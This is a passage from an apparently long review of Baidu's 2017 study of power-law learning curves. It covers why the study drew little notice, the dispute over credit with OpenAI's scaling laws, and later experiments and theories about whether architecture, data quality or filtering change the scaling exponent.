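Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, six months before Baidu's paper. Baidu's language, translation and speech networks were all recurrent, and over the next few years transformers replaced recurrent networks in most work on text. By 2019, readers could reasonably wonder whether the exponents Baidu had measured still mattered.

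The paper offered an answer to that doubt. If a change of design only shifts the learning curve, the exponents should have stayed the same after the move to transformers. But Baidu had not tested a transformer, so readers had to take this on trust. The move to transformers was also too gradual to explain the quiet reception in early 2018, when recurrent networks were still common, though it better explains why interest did not grow later.

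The authors' backgrounds probably mattered more at first. Several of them came from the study of computer hardware. Hestness's previous journal article, from 2015, was with the computer architects Mark Hill and David Wood, and Diamos had a doctorate in computer engineering. Two of the four parts of the paper's discussion concern operations and hardware design. The lead authors then presented their work mainly to people who build or buy computers:

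- In January 2018, less than seven weeks after the paper came out, Diamos gave a podcast interview about training with 16-bit numbers. According to TWIML's *Accelerating Deep Learning with Mixed Precision Arithmetic with Greg Diamos* (2018), it preceded a talk on the next generation of AI chips.
- In September 2018 Hestness spoke at an industry conference run by O'Reilly and Intel, in a programme category for platforms and infrastructure.
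- In February 2019 Hestness and colleagues had 25 minutes at a conference on parallel programming to present their projections, in a session called "Big Data".
- Later that year Diamos (2019), in *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters*, spoke at Nvidia's developer conference.

The last of these talks was meant to explain, with theory as well as experiments, why deep learning scales so predictably. The 2017 paper had left that question open, and the answer should have interested machine-learning researchers. Diamos later told Nutanix that his group had consulted experts in learning theory and that he finally understood the reason. But the developers at Nvidia's conference were less likely than researchers to test such an explanation.

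The Baidu team promoted its result to a different audience from the one that later made scaling laws famous. This choice made sense for researchers who wanted faster chips with more memory, and there is no sign that they saw it as a missed opportunity at the time.

### The break-up of the lab

Ng, who was the lab's best-known figure and had long argued for larger networks, left Baidu in March 2017, nine months before the paper appeared. Neither he nor Coates, who had led the lab under him, was among its nine authors, none of whom had a reputation comparable to Ng's. The study lost a prominent advocate when Ng left, though it is impossible to know how much difference he would have made.

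Events inside the lab are less clear. Big Technology, which reported the fights over the lab's technology, blames the later exodus of talent on "meddling from powerbrokers in China". It gives no source for this, and Ng declined to comment. It also dates the lab's decline to around the time of the 2015 dinner that preceded OpenAI's founding.

Other evidence points to a slower decline. Diamos told Nutanix that the team grew a lot between its success with speech and the year of scaling experiments. He and Hestness were still presenting work for Baidu in 2019. The conflicts may well have begun in 2015, but the lab had not collapsed by the end of that year.

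The study had both people and computation, so the break-up did not deprive it of either. But the break-up may explain why nobody at Baidu built on the study. Hestness moved to Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, and Diamos co-founded the AI company Lamini and MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. By the time the result became valuable, the people who had produced it worked in several places.

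### No GPT-3 at Baidu

OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months after publishing its scaling laws. Amodei, Kaplan and others worked on both. Branwen's essay compares GPT-3's loss with the earlier curves and finds that the improvement continued much as OpenAI had forecast. People who doubted the curves could now check them against a model far larger than those in the original experiments.

Baidu's researchers had made their own forecasts but did not build the models they described. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, according to Branwen, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. Baidu's lab had sustained about 3 trillion operations a second on each GPU for its speech networks in 2015. At that speed, the 50 years of GPU time used for the 2017 study come to about 5 × 10^21 operations, so training GPT-3 once took around 60 times as much computation as the whole study. The ratio would be smaller if Baidu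 used faster chips for part of the work. Big Technology puts the cost of GPT-3 in the tens of millions of dollars.

Of the possible explanations, the lack of a large model best fits the comparison between the two papers, and it also fits the timing of public interest. Branwen writes that GPT-3 finally drew some public notice after OpenAI let people try it, when the curves and the model's test scores were already available. People responded to a system that could write and answer questions, and then became interested in the measurements that had encouraged OpenAI to build it. This explanation remains an inference, because the two papers also differed in their networks, their advice and the fame of the labs behind them, and one comparison cannot separate those effects.

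### How credit returned

Specialists credited Baidu well before the press did. OpenAI's paper cited the 2017 study as perhaps the closest earlier work. In early 2022, students presented the study in AI researcher Irina Rish's course on neural scaling laws, according to one presenter's notes. According to Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review*, the modern study of scaling laws "arguably" began with Hestness and colleagues.

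The paper drew wider attention in 2024, when scaling laws had become the usual explanation for the success of ChatGPT and its competitors. In March, Diamos told Nutanix that his group had found "a repeatable recipe for intelligence". In November, Amodei described his time at Baidu on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and his remarks revived an argument over whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws first. That month, *TIME* traced the finding to Baidu's 2017 paper and credited OpenAI with coining the term "scaling laws" in 2020.

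The South China Morning Post reported on the argument in an article that survives in a reworded copy, Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* The copy notes that people widely credit the law to OpenAI's 2020 paper, and contrasts this with Amodei's recollections of speech recognition at Baidu. He was describing informal observations from late 2014, which are weak evidence for priority because many engineers must have noticed that larger models did better. The 2017 paper is much stronger evidence because it has a date, a method and exponents that others could check.

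In a letter at the end of 2024, Ng wrote that his team at Baidu had shown performance improving "linearly on a log-log scale" as a model grows, and called this a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. Baidu's work was a precursor, but his description fits OpenAI's results better. The straight lines in the 2017 paper relate error to the amount of data, with the network enlarged to match. Baidu never published a power law for error against model size alone, and the size sweep in *Deep Speech 2* was too small to establish one.

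### The competing claims

The case for crediting Baidu is that its team published power-law learning curves for deep networks in four domains just over two years before OpenAI's paper, and measured how the best network size grew with the data. In 2017 the team claimed only that, to the best of its knowledge, it was the first to characterise these trends empirically across a broad range of applications and models. Later claims are stronger. For example, a biography of Hestness on TWIML's site states that the work was the first to demonstrate predictable scaling laws for modern deep learning, and that it "sparked a trend" of such studies. The first claim is defensible if "modern deep learning" excludes the small networks of the 1990s and a single speech recogniser, but the second is harder to support because nobody has shown that the study prompted OpenAI's measurements.

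OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* added computation as a variable and reported some trends over more than seven orders of magnitude, whereas Baidu's curves covered two to three orders of magnitude of data. It also gave labs a rule for dividing a budget between network size and data. That rule later proved wrong, but it addressed the question that labs with large budgets needed answered. Most importantly, OpenAI acted on its findings, which is a good reason to credit the company with making scaling laws important, but not with discovering that error follows a power law.

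Earlier work also has a claim to credit. Cortes and colleagues had extrapolated power laws for neural networks at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, and Banko and Brill had trained simple learners on a billion words by 2001. Hestness and colleagues cite Banko and Brill as a forerunner, and Branwen places GPT-3 in the same line of research. Epoch AI points to even older theory from statistical physics.

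Ng adds an example from Stanford. In 2010 he presented a plot by Coates and Honglak Lee that showed accuracy rising with the number of features, or patterns in the input, that a model could learn. The improvement appeared across a range of models, and Ng calls the plot his biggest single reason for starting Google Brain. It strongly influenced what he built, including, indirectly, the lab at Baidu. But he describes it only as showing that larger models performed better, not as giving a formula for the improvement.

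Much of the disagreement is about what "scaling law" means. Credit for describing a neural network's error with a power law goes back at least to the 1990s. Baidu has the strongest claim to providing evidence that such a law holds across very different deep-learning tasks. The law relating loss to training computation, which can guide how a budget is used, is mainly OpenAI's contribution, although Rosenfeld and colleagues had already combined data and network size in one formula.

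Errors in the retellings make the direct link from Baidu to OpenAI look stronger than it is. Diamos dates the paper to 2016, the year Amodei joined OpenAI, which wrongly suggests that Amodei arrived with the study finished. The correct date is more than a year later. Nutanix's introduction places the work in "the 2000s", before the lab existed. Big Technology relies on the speech paper in its account of how scaling laws emerged and says the paper showed that model size "directly correlated" with performance, but the power law that Amodei and colleagues reported there related performance to the amount of data.

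## 2020–2026: Later tests of Baidu's claims about exponents

In 2017 Baidu's researchers made three testable claims about the slope of a learning curve: better network designs did not change it, no theory explained its value, and nobody had found a way to make it steeper. The first claim has held up for small design changes, but probably not for the move from recurrent networks to transformers. Theories can now predict the slope in some settings. Better data has saved a lot of computation, but there is little evidence that it changes the slope in large training runs.

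### What "slope" means in each test

Baidu's slope describes how error falls with data when the network is the best size for each amount of data. Most later comparisons of network designs did not measure this. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, also varied the data, but for networks of fixed size. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, varied network size and kept the training text the same. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compares LSTMs with transformers by parameter count, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares them by training computation.

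| Study | What the slope measures | Designs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Cross-entropy against data, at a fixed network size | Two kinds of transformer and a transformer-LSTM hybrid | −0.285 for all three |
| Tay and colleagues | Fall in cross-entropy as larger networks use more computation | Ten designs, mostly variants of the transformer | 0.08 to 0.54 |
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | Cross-entropy against parameters | Transformers and LSTMs | LSTMs fall behind on later tokens |
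| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Cross-entropy above a floor, against training computation | Transformers and LSTMs | −0.093 and −0.067 |

### One slope for three translation designs

Bansal and colleagues trained networks at Google to translate English into German, using 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs, up to about a hundred times as many as Baidu had. They fitted each curve with

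loss = α × (1/n + c)^p

where n is the number of sentence pairs in millions and c is a constant that is smaller for networks with more capacity. While data are scarce, 1/n is much larger than c and the loss falls as n^(−p). Once data are plentiful, c dominates and the loss levels off at α × c^p. For the standard translation transformer c was 0.057, so the change came at around 1/0.057, or 18 million pairs.

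The team compared three designs with about 300 million parameters each. One was the standard transformer, with an encoder for the English and a decoder for the German. Another was a decoder-only transformer, which handles both languages as a single sequence, as GPT models do. The third was a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. The same exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three curves closely. While data are scarce, a worse design therefore needs a fixed multiple of the data that a better one needs to reach any given loss. By the fitted constants, the hybrid needs about 8% more sentence pairs than the standard transformer.

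This is good support for Baidu's claim, from a wider range of data than Baidu had. But only half of the hybrid was an LSTM, and fitting three curves jointly can hide small differences between them. The researchers also chose their training settings for one transformer on 2.2 billion pairs and used the same settings for the rest.

The curves crossed despite having equal exponents. According to the fitted constants, the decoder-only network has the lower loss below about 9.5 million pairs and the standard transformer has the lower loss above that, because the decoder-only network ran out of capacity sooner. Baidu's claim was about composite curves, in which a larger network would already be in use by that point. Anyone who follows Baidu's advice to compare designs on small datasets therefore has to increase the network's size with the data when extrapolating.

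### Ten designs at many sizes

Tay and colleagues trained more than 100 language networks with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The team included Sharan Narang, a co-author of the Baidu study. Every network trained for the same number of updates on the same collection of web text, so the study measured how much each design gained from being larger but not how much it would gain from more data.

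Their slope is the slope of a straight line through the results, not a power-law exponent. They report 0.54 for the standard transformer. This figure matches the published losses if it means the drop in cross-entropy, in nats, for each tenfold increase in the computation used by one forward pass (a single run from input to output). A variant with gated layers had a slope of 0.49. A network that used lightweight convolutions instead of attention had 0.32, and the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, had 0.25. The standard transformer had the steepest slope of all, but it did not always have the lowest loss at a given size.

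Some of the curves crossed. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). Comparing them only at the smallest size would have favored the design that did worse at the largest.

The exact slopes are less reliable than the crossings. The calculation that reproduces the standard transformer's slope of 0.54 gives about 0.49 for the Performer's four published sizes, instead of 0.25. The researchers may have included other networks in the fit that gave 0.25. All the designs also shared one optimizer and learning-rate schedule, which may have suited the standard transformer best. Still, the Performer's curve did flatten early. Between the two largest sizes the two designs shared, its cross-entropy fell by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for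 the standard transformer.

The study also showed that a learning curve that tracks only the loss can miss large differences in how useful two designs are. The largest MLP-Mixer, a network whose encoder has no attention, reached a cross-entropy of 1.61, the same as the second-largest standard transformer. After both were trained further on language-understanding tasks, the Mixer scored 57.3 on a standard set of those tasks and the transformer scored 86.4.

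### LSTMs against transformers

The strongest evidence against a fixed exponent comes from small networks. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on web text, choosing the learning rate separately for each design. They recorded the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of computation, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the rest. The exponent was −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, compared with 50 years of GPU time for Baidu's curves.

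Because the two lines are not parallel, the transformer's advantage has no single value. To match an LSTM trained with computation C, a transformer needs less computation by a factor that grows as

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

so the factor nearly doubles with every tenfold increase. In the experiments it was about 8 at a loss of 3.4 nats above the floor and 29 at 2.5 nats. Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, it comes to 352 for a transformer built and sized according to the practice of 2020. An earlier analysis of 230 published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had expressed the transformer's contribution as one multiple of computation.

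Smaller changes barely affected the exponent, as Baidu had said. When the MIT team reversed four post-2017 improvements to a modern transformer, the exponent moved only from −0.093 to −0.089. Replacing the Adam optimizer with SGD also hardly changed it. Baidu had found the same when it compared the two optimizers, though it never tested this design.

The LSTM exponent is the weak point in the MIT team's estimate of a 3,360-fold total gain for 2023. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives estimates from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The team found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs and accepts that better settings could narrow the gap. It also updated the LSTMs' parameters using stretches of only 32 tokens, while the transformers could use 128. Its two-layer LSTMs had a shallower slope than its one-layer ones, which conflicts with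 Baidu's finding that two-layer and four-layer LSTMs improved at the same rate.

A difference in the slope against computation also need not be a difference in Baidu's slope against data. Suppose that the loss above the floor is a/p^y + b/n^x, the sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2019, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. With the best division of computation C between the two, the loss above the floor falls as

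C^(−xy/(x+y))

If x is 0.186 for both designs, and y is 0.186 for transformers and 0.105 for LSTMs, the formula gives exponents of −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, exactly as measured. In that case, the LSTM would gain as much as the transformer from extra data but less from extra parameters. Baidu's claim could therefore be true of data but false of the computation a lab has to pay for.

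OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that LSTMs do worse on later tokens, which may explain their shallower slope. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that language models improve with more text by learning to use more distant context. If so, a network that cannot use distant words should gain less from more text. Baidu's word models were all recurrent, so a common difficulty with distant context may partly explain why they shared an exponent.

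### The exponent as a count of dimensions

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but real photographs differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as the angle, the lighting and the objects in view. Their points lie on a lower-dimensional surface called a manifold, and the number of independent directions on it is its intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Jared Kaplan, who had just co-led OpenAI's scaling study, proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) that this dimension sets the exponent.

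Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, give the argument for data. With n training examples spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as n^(−1/d). Suppose that the network fits its training examples exactly and in effect draws straight lines between them. If the true answer varies smoothly, the network's mistake at the new point is proportional to the square of that distance. A loss such as squared error then squares the mistake again, so

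loss ∝ n^(−4/d)

If d is 10, halving the distance takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data and cuts the loss by a factor of 2^4 = 16, so the exponent is −0.4. By this argument, exponents are much smaller than classical theory predicted because real data vary in many ways at once. It also explains why different networks might share a slope, if they represent the data with the same number of dimensions.

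Solving the formula for dimension gives about 11 from Baidu's image exponent for cross-entropy, −0.35, and about 61 from its word exponent, −0.066. These estimates are only as reliable as the fitted exponents. If the word curve has a floor of 2.1 nats, its exponent roughly doubles and the implied dimension drops to about 31.

A proper test requires measuring the dimension d separately. Bahri and colleagues first trained networks to imitate another network with random parameters. They could set the input dimension in this experiment, and the exponents followed 4/d. They then tested two kinds of network on standard image datasets, where they had to estimate the dimension, and called the relationship "less clear". The theory therefore works when the experiment is built to satisfy its assumptions, but the evidence for it on real images is weak.

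They also identified a second regime, which partly supports the classical theory. When a network of fixed size has far more data than it can use, the gap between its loss and its best possible loss shrinks as 1/n, whatever the design or dataset, which matches the exponent of −1 from the 1990s. Bansal and colleagues built this behaviour into their formula and confirmed it on the largest translation datasets. Baidu's fixed-size translation curves were shallower than even −0.5, perhaps because its dataset was too small to reach the steeper regime.

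The two groups got different results for noise. Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to images or switching datasets strongly affected the exponent, while merging the labels into broader classes had no effect. Bansal and colleagues corrupted the English sentences in some runs and the German ones in others, and the same exponent fitted both. If the exponent does reflect the data's dimension, noise evidently adds dimensions to images but not to sentences, and neither group explains why.

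### Theories from 2025 and 2026

Another line of theory starts from patterns in the data instead of distances. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, sort the patterns that a very wide network can pick up from the strongest to the weakest. They assume that the strength of the k-th pattern falls as k^(−1−r), and that its share of the correct answer falls as k^(−1−s). A network with n examples learns the patterns that stand out from the noise in training, which are roughly the first

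K ∝ n^(1/(1+r))

The loss is then the share of the answer carried by all the weaker patterns. Adding up k^(−1−s) for every k beyond K gives something proportional to K^(−s), so

loss ∝ n^(−s/(1+r))

If r is 1 and s is 0.5, sixteen times as much data lets the network learn four times as many patterns, and the loss halves. That gives an exponent of −0.25, close to what Baidu measured for speech.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues then asked whether small departures from this idealised network would change the result. They used the renormalization group, a method physicists developed to find which microscopic details of a material affect its behaviour at large scales. For the networks they studied, the effects of a limited width or a slightly different loss function fade as the amount of data grows. That would explain why minor design changes don't alter the slope. The architecture can still matter,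 because it helps determine how quickly the patterns weaken. The theory also assumes power laws in the data, so it doesn't fully explain where the exponent comes from.

*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) tracks the error during training as the overall magnitude of the network's parameters grows, and uses this to derive the usual scaling laws for fully trained networks. The same kinds of law appeared across several architectures and datasets, but their exponents depended on the architecture, the dataset and the training method. This suggests that Baidu was right that the power-law form is general, but concluded too soon that a model's design has no effect on the exponent.

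Of these newer theories, the one by Cagnetta and colleagues comes closest to what Baidu had asked for, because it predicts the exponent for language from two measured properties of the text. None of the theories predicts the exponents in all four of Baidu's domains.

### Choosing the data

Hestness and colleagues had suggested that changes to the data might improve the exponent, which changes to the network had failed to do. A simple problem shows why. A learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example gives a number and whether it lies above or below the cut-off. After n random examples, the range that could still contain the cut-off is about 1/n wide, and most new examples fall outside it and add no information. If the learner can instead choose the number in the middle of the range each time, the range halves with every example, reaching 1/1,024 after ten, so the error falls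 exponentially.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to existing datasets by pruning them, that is, discarding the less useful examples before training. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, their result was that error can fall exponentially with the amount of data, instead of as a power law, given the right measure for choosing what to prune.

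In the simple problem, a learner that selects from a fixed collection can only pick an example in the middle of a very small gap if the collection contains one. To get the gap down to 1/1,024, it needs a collection of about a thousand examples, even though it trains on ten. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of examples used for training, but still only as 1/n when n is the number collected. The same limit probably applies to real data, so pruning of this kind reduces computation, but a company would still have to gather more speech or text.

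Ordinary filtering has not changed the exponent. Bansal and colleagues took about 750 million sentence pairs from the web and applied two filters that remove bad translations. One kept about 300 million pairs and the other kept half. A single exponent, −0.278, fitted both the filtered and unfiltered data. When data were scarce, using 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs compensated for not applying the stricter filter. On very large datasets, all three versions gave nearly the same loss. The stricter filter discards 60% of the pairs, so a team with little text and plenty of computation might do better to keep everything.

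Deliberate damage to the text was harder to offset. The researchers scrambled 10% of the characters, deleted 15% of the words and mismatched 10% of the sentence pairs. On small datasets, they needed about 1.5 times as much data to make up for damage to the English side, and about three times as much for damage to the German side, which the network had to produce. On the largest datasets, the network trained on damaged German levelled off at more than twice the loss of the one trained on clean text, and more data could not close that gap.

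One change to the data did alter the slope. Baidu had proposed generating new examples as a possible way to steepen the curve, but generating them by back-translation made it shallower. In back-translation, a second network translates real German sentences into English, and the main network trains on the resulting pairs, so the training data can come from German text alone. The exponent was −0.198 for such pairs and −0.271 for human translations. At those slopes, halving the loss takes 33 times as much back-translated data, compared with 13 times as much human-translated data. Using a larger network for the back-translation lowered the loss without changing the exponent. The curve is probably shallower because the second network repeats the same mistakes, which more of its output cannot correct.

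### What better data has achieved at scale

For language models, the benefit of better data has so far been a saving in computation. Li and colleagues (2024), whose DataComp-LM project compared collections of web text, claimed a tenfold gain in training efficiency for their own filtered collection. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that most older collections in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another, in training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 operations.

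Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared gains from data with gains from models. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times as much computation, and replacing the 2019 recipe, GPT-2's, with the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent.

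The small figure for recipes is consistent with the MIT experiments, where changes to the transformer since 2017 also made only a modest difference. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to the transformer, the one design change that seems to have altered the slope. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as plausible that, across the field as a whole, much of what people call algorithmic progress came from better data and from a few changes whose benefits grow with computation.

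In Baidu's terms, a twelvefold saving at one budget is still a shift of the curve, and it doesn't show whether the slope changed. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for larger models. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs but a large one can spare, and a strict filter leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it many times. If they are right, the curves for filtered and unfiltered text get closer as models grow, and the filtered curve has the shallower slope. They make a similar prediction about the Pile, a varied collection of 22 sources, which did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText in their runs but which they expect to do better than OpenWebText in larger ones.

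Engineers can reconstruct a sound recording exactly from a finite number of samples per second if it contains no frequencies above a known limit. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) conjectured that real data are limited in a similar way, and that a suitable "Nyquist learner", named after the engineer associated with that sampling rule, could reach the lowest possible error with a finite dataset. This remains a conjecture, but an experiment with small pictures suggested that there was room for improvement. One network labelled the pictures and others learned from its labels. The larger students could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly, yet their error levelled off above zero. Since the task had no irreducible error, the obstacle was the way networks learn.

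### Speech, translation and images since 2017

The transformer also seems to have changed the slope in speech. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs. Baidu's two speech networks had shared a slope, but both were recurrent. The 2021 result came four years before the MIT experiments on text, and the speech and text results together are better evidence than either alone.

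In translation, the form of Baidu's curve has held up better than its exponent. Bansal and colleagues at Google found a smooth curve over a thousandfold range of data, and their formula predicted the losses of a network left out of the fit. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated part of the study with Chinese and English. The exponents were mostly similar for test sentences from news, patents and Wikipedia, and a standard score of translation quality rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. They describe their exponents as in the same range as Baidu's. That is true of one of Baidu's fixed-size networks, at −0.30, but Baidu's composite curve, at −0.128, was less than half as steep. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since Baidu counted wrong word pieces and Bansal and colleagues used cross-entropy.

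Rosenfeld found Baidu's three-part curve in sparse image networks, a setting Baidu had only discussed. As Rosenfeld removed more of a network's connections, the error first stayed flat, then rose as a power law of the share that remained, and finally levelled off at a high value. One formula described the error across thousands of combinations of depth, width, amount of data and share of connections remaining. Chip designers can use such a formula to calculate how much accuracy a sparse network loses.

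More recent work suggests that one straight section may not be enough. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) describe a learning curve as a chain of straight sections on logarithmic axes, joined by smooth bends. Their formula covers data, parameters, training steps and settings such as the learning rate together, and it allows error to rise, as it does when a network overfits. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than simpler formulas on the same results. Baidu's sketch, with its plateau, slope and second plateau, is a chain with two bends. For a single variable, each additional bend adds three constants to the fit, whereas Baidu's whole power law has two. Fitting the curve therefore requires many more training runs, and runs that all lie on one straight section cannot show where the next bend will come.
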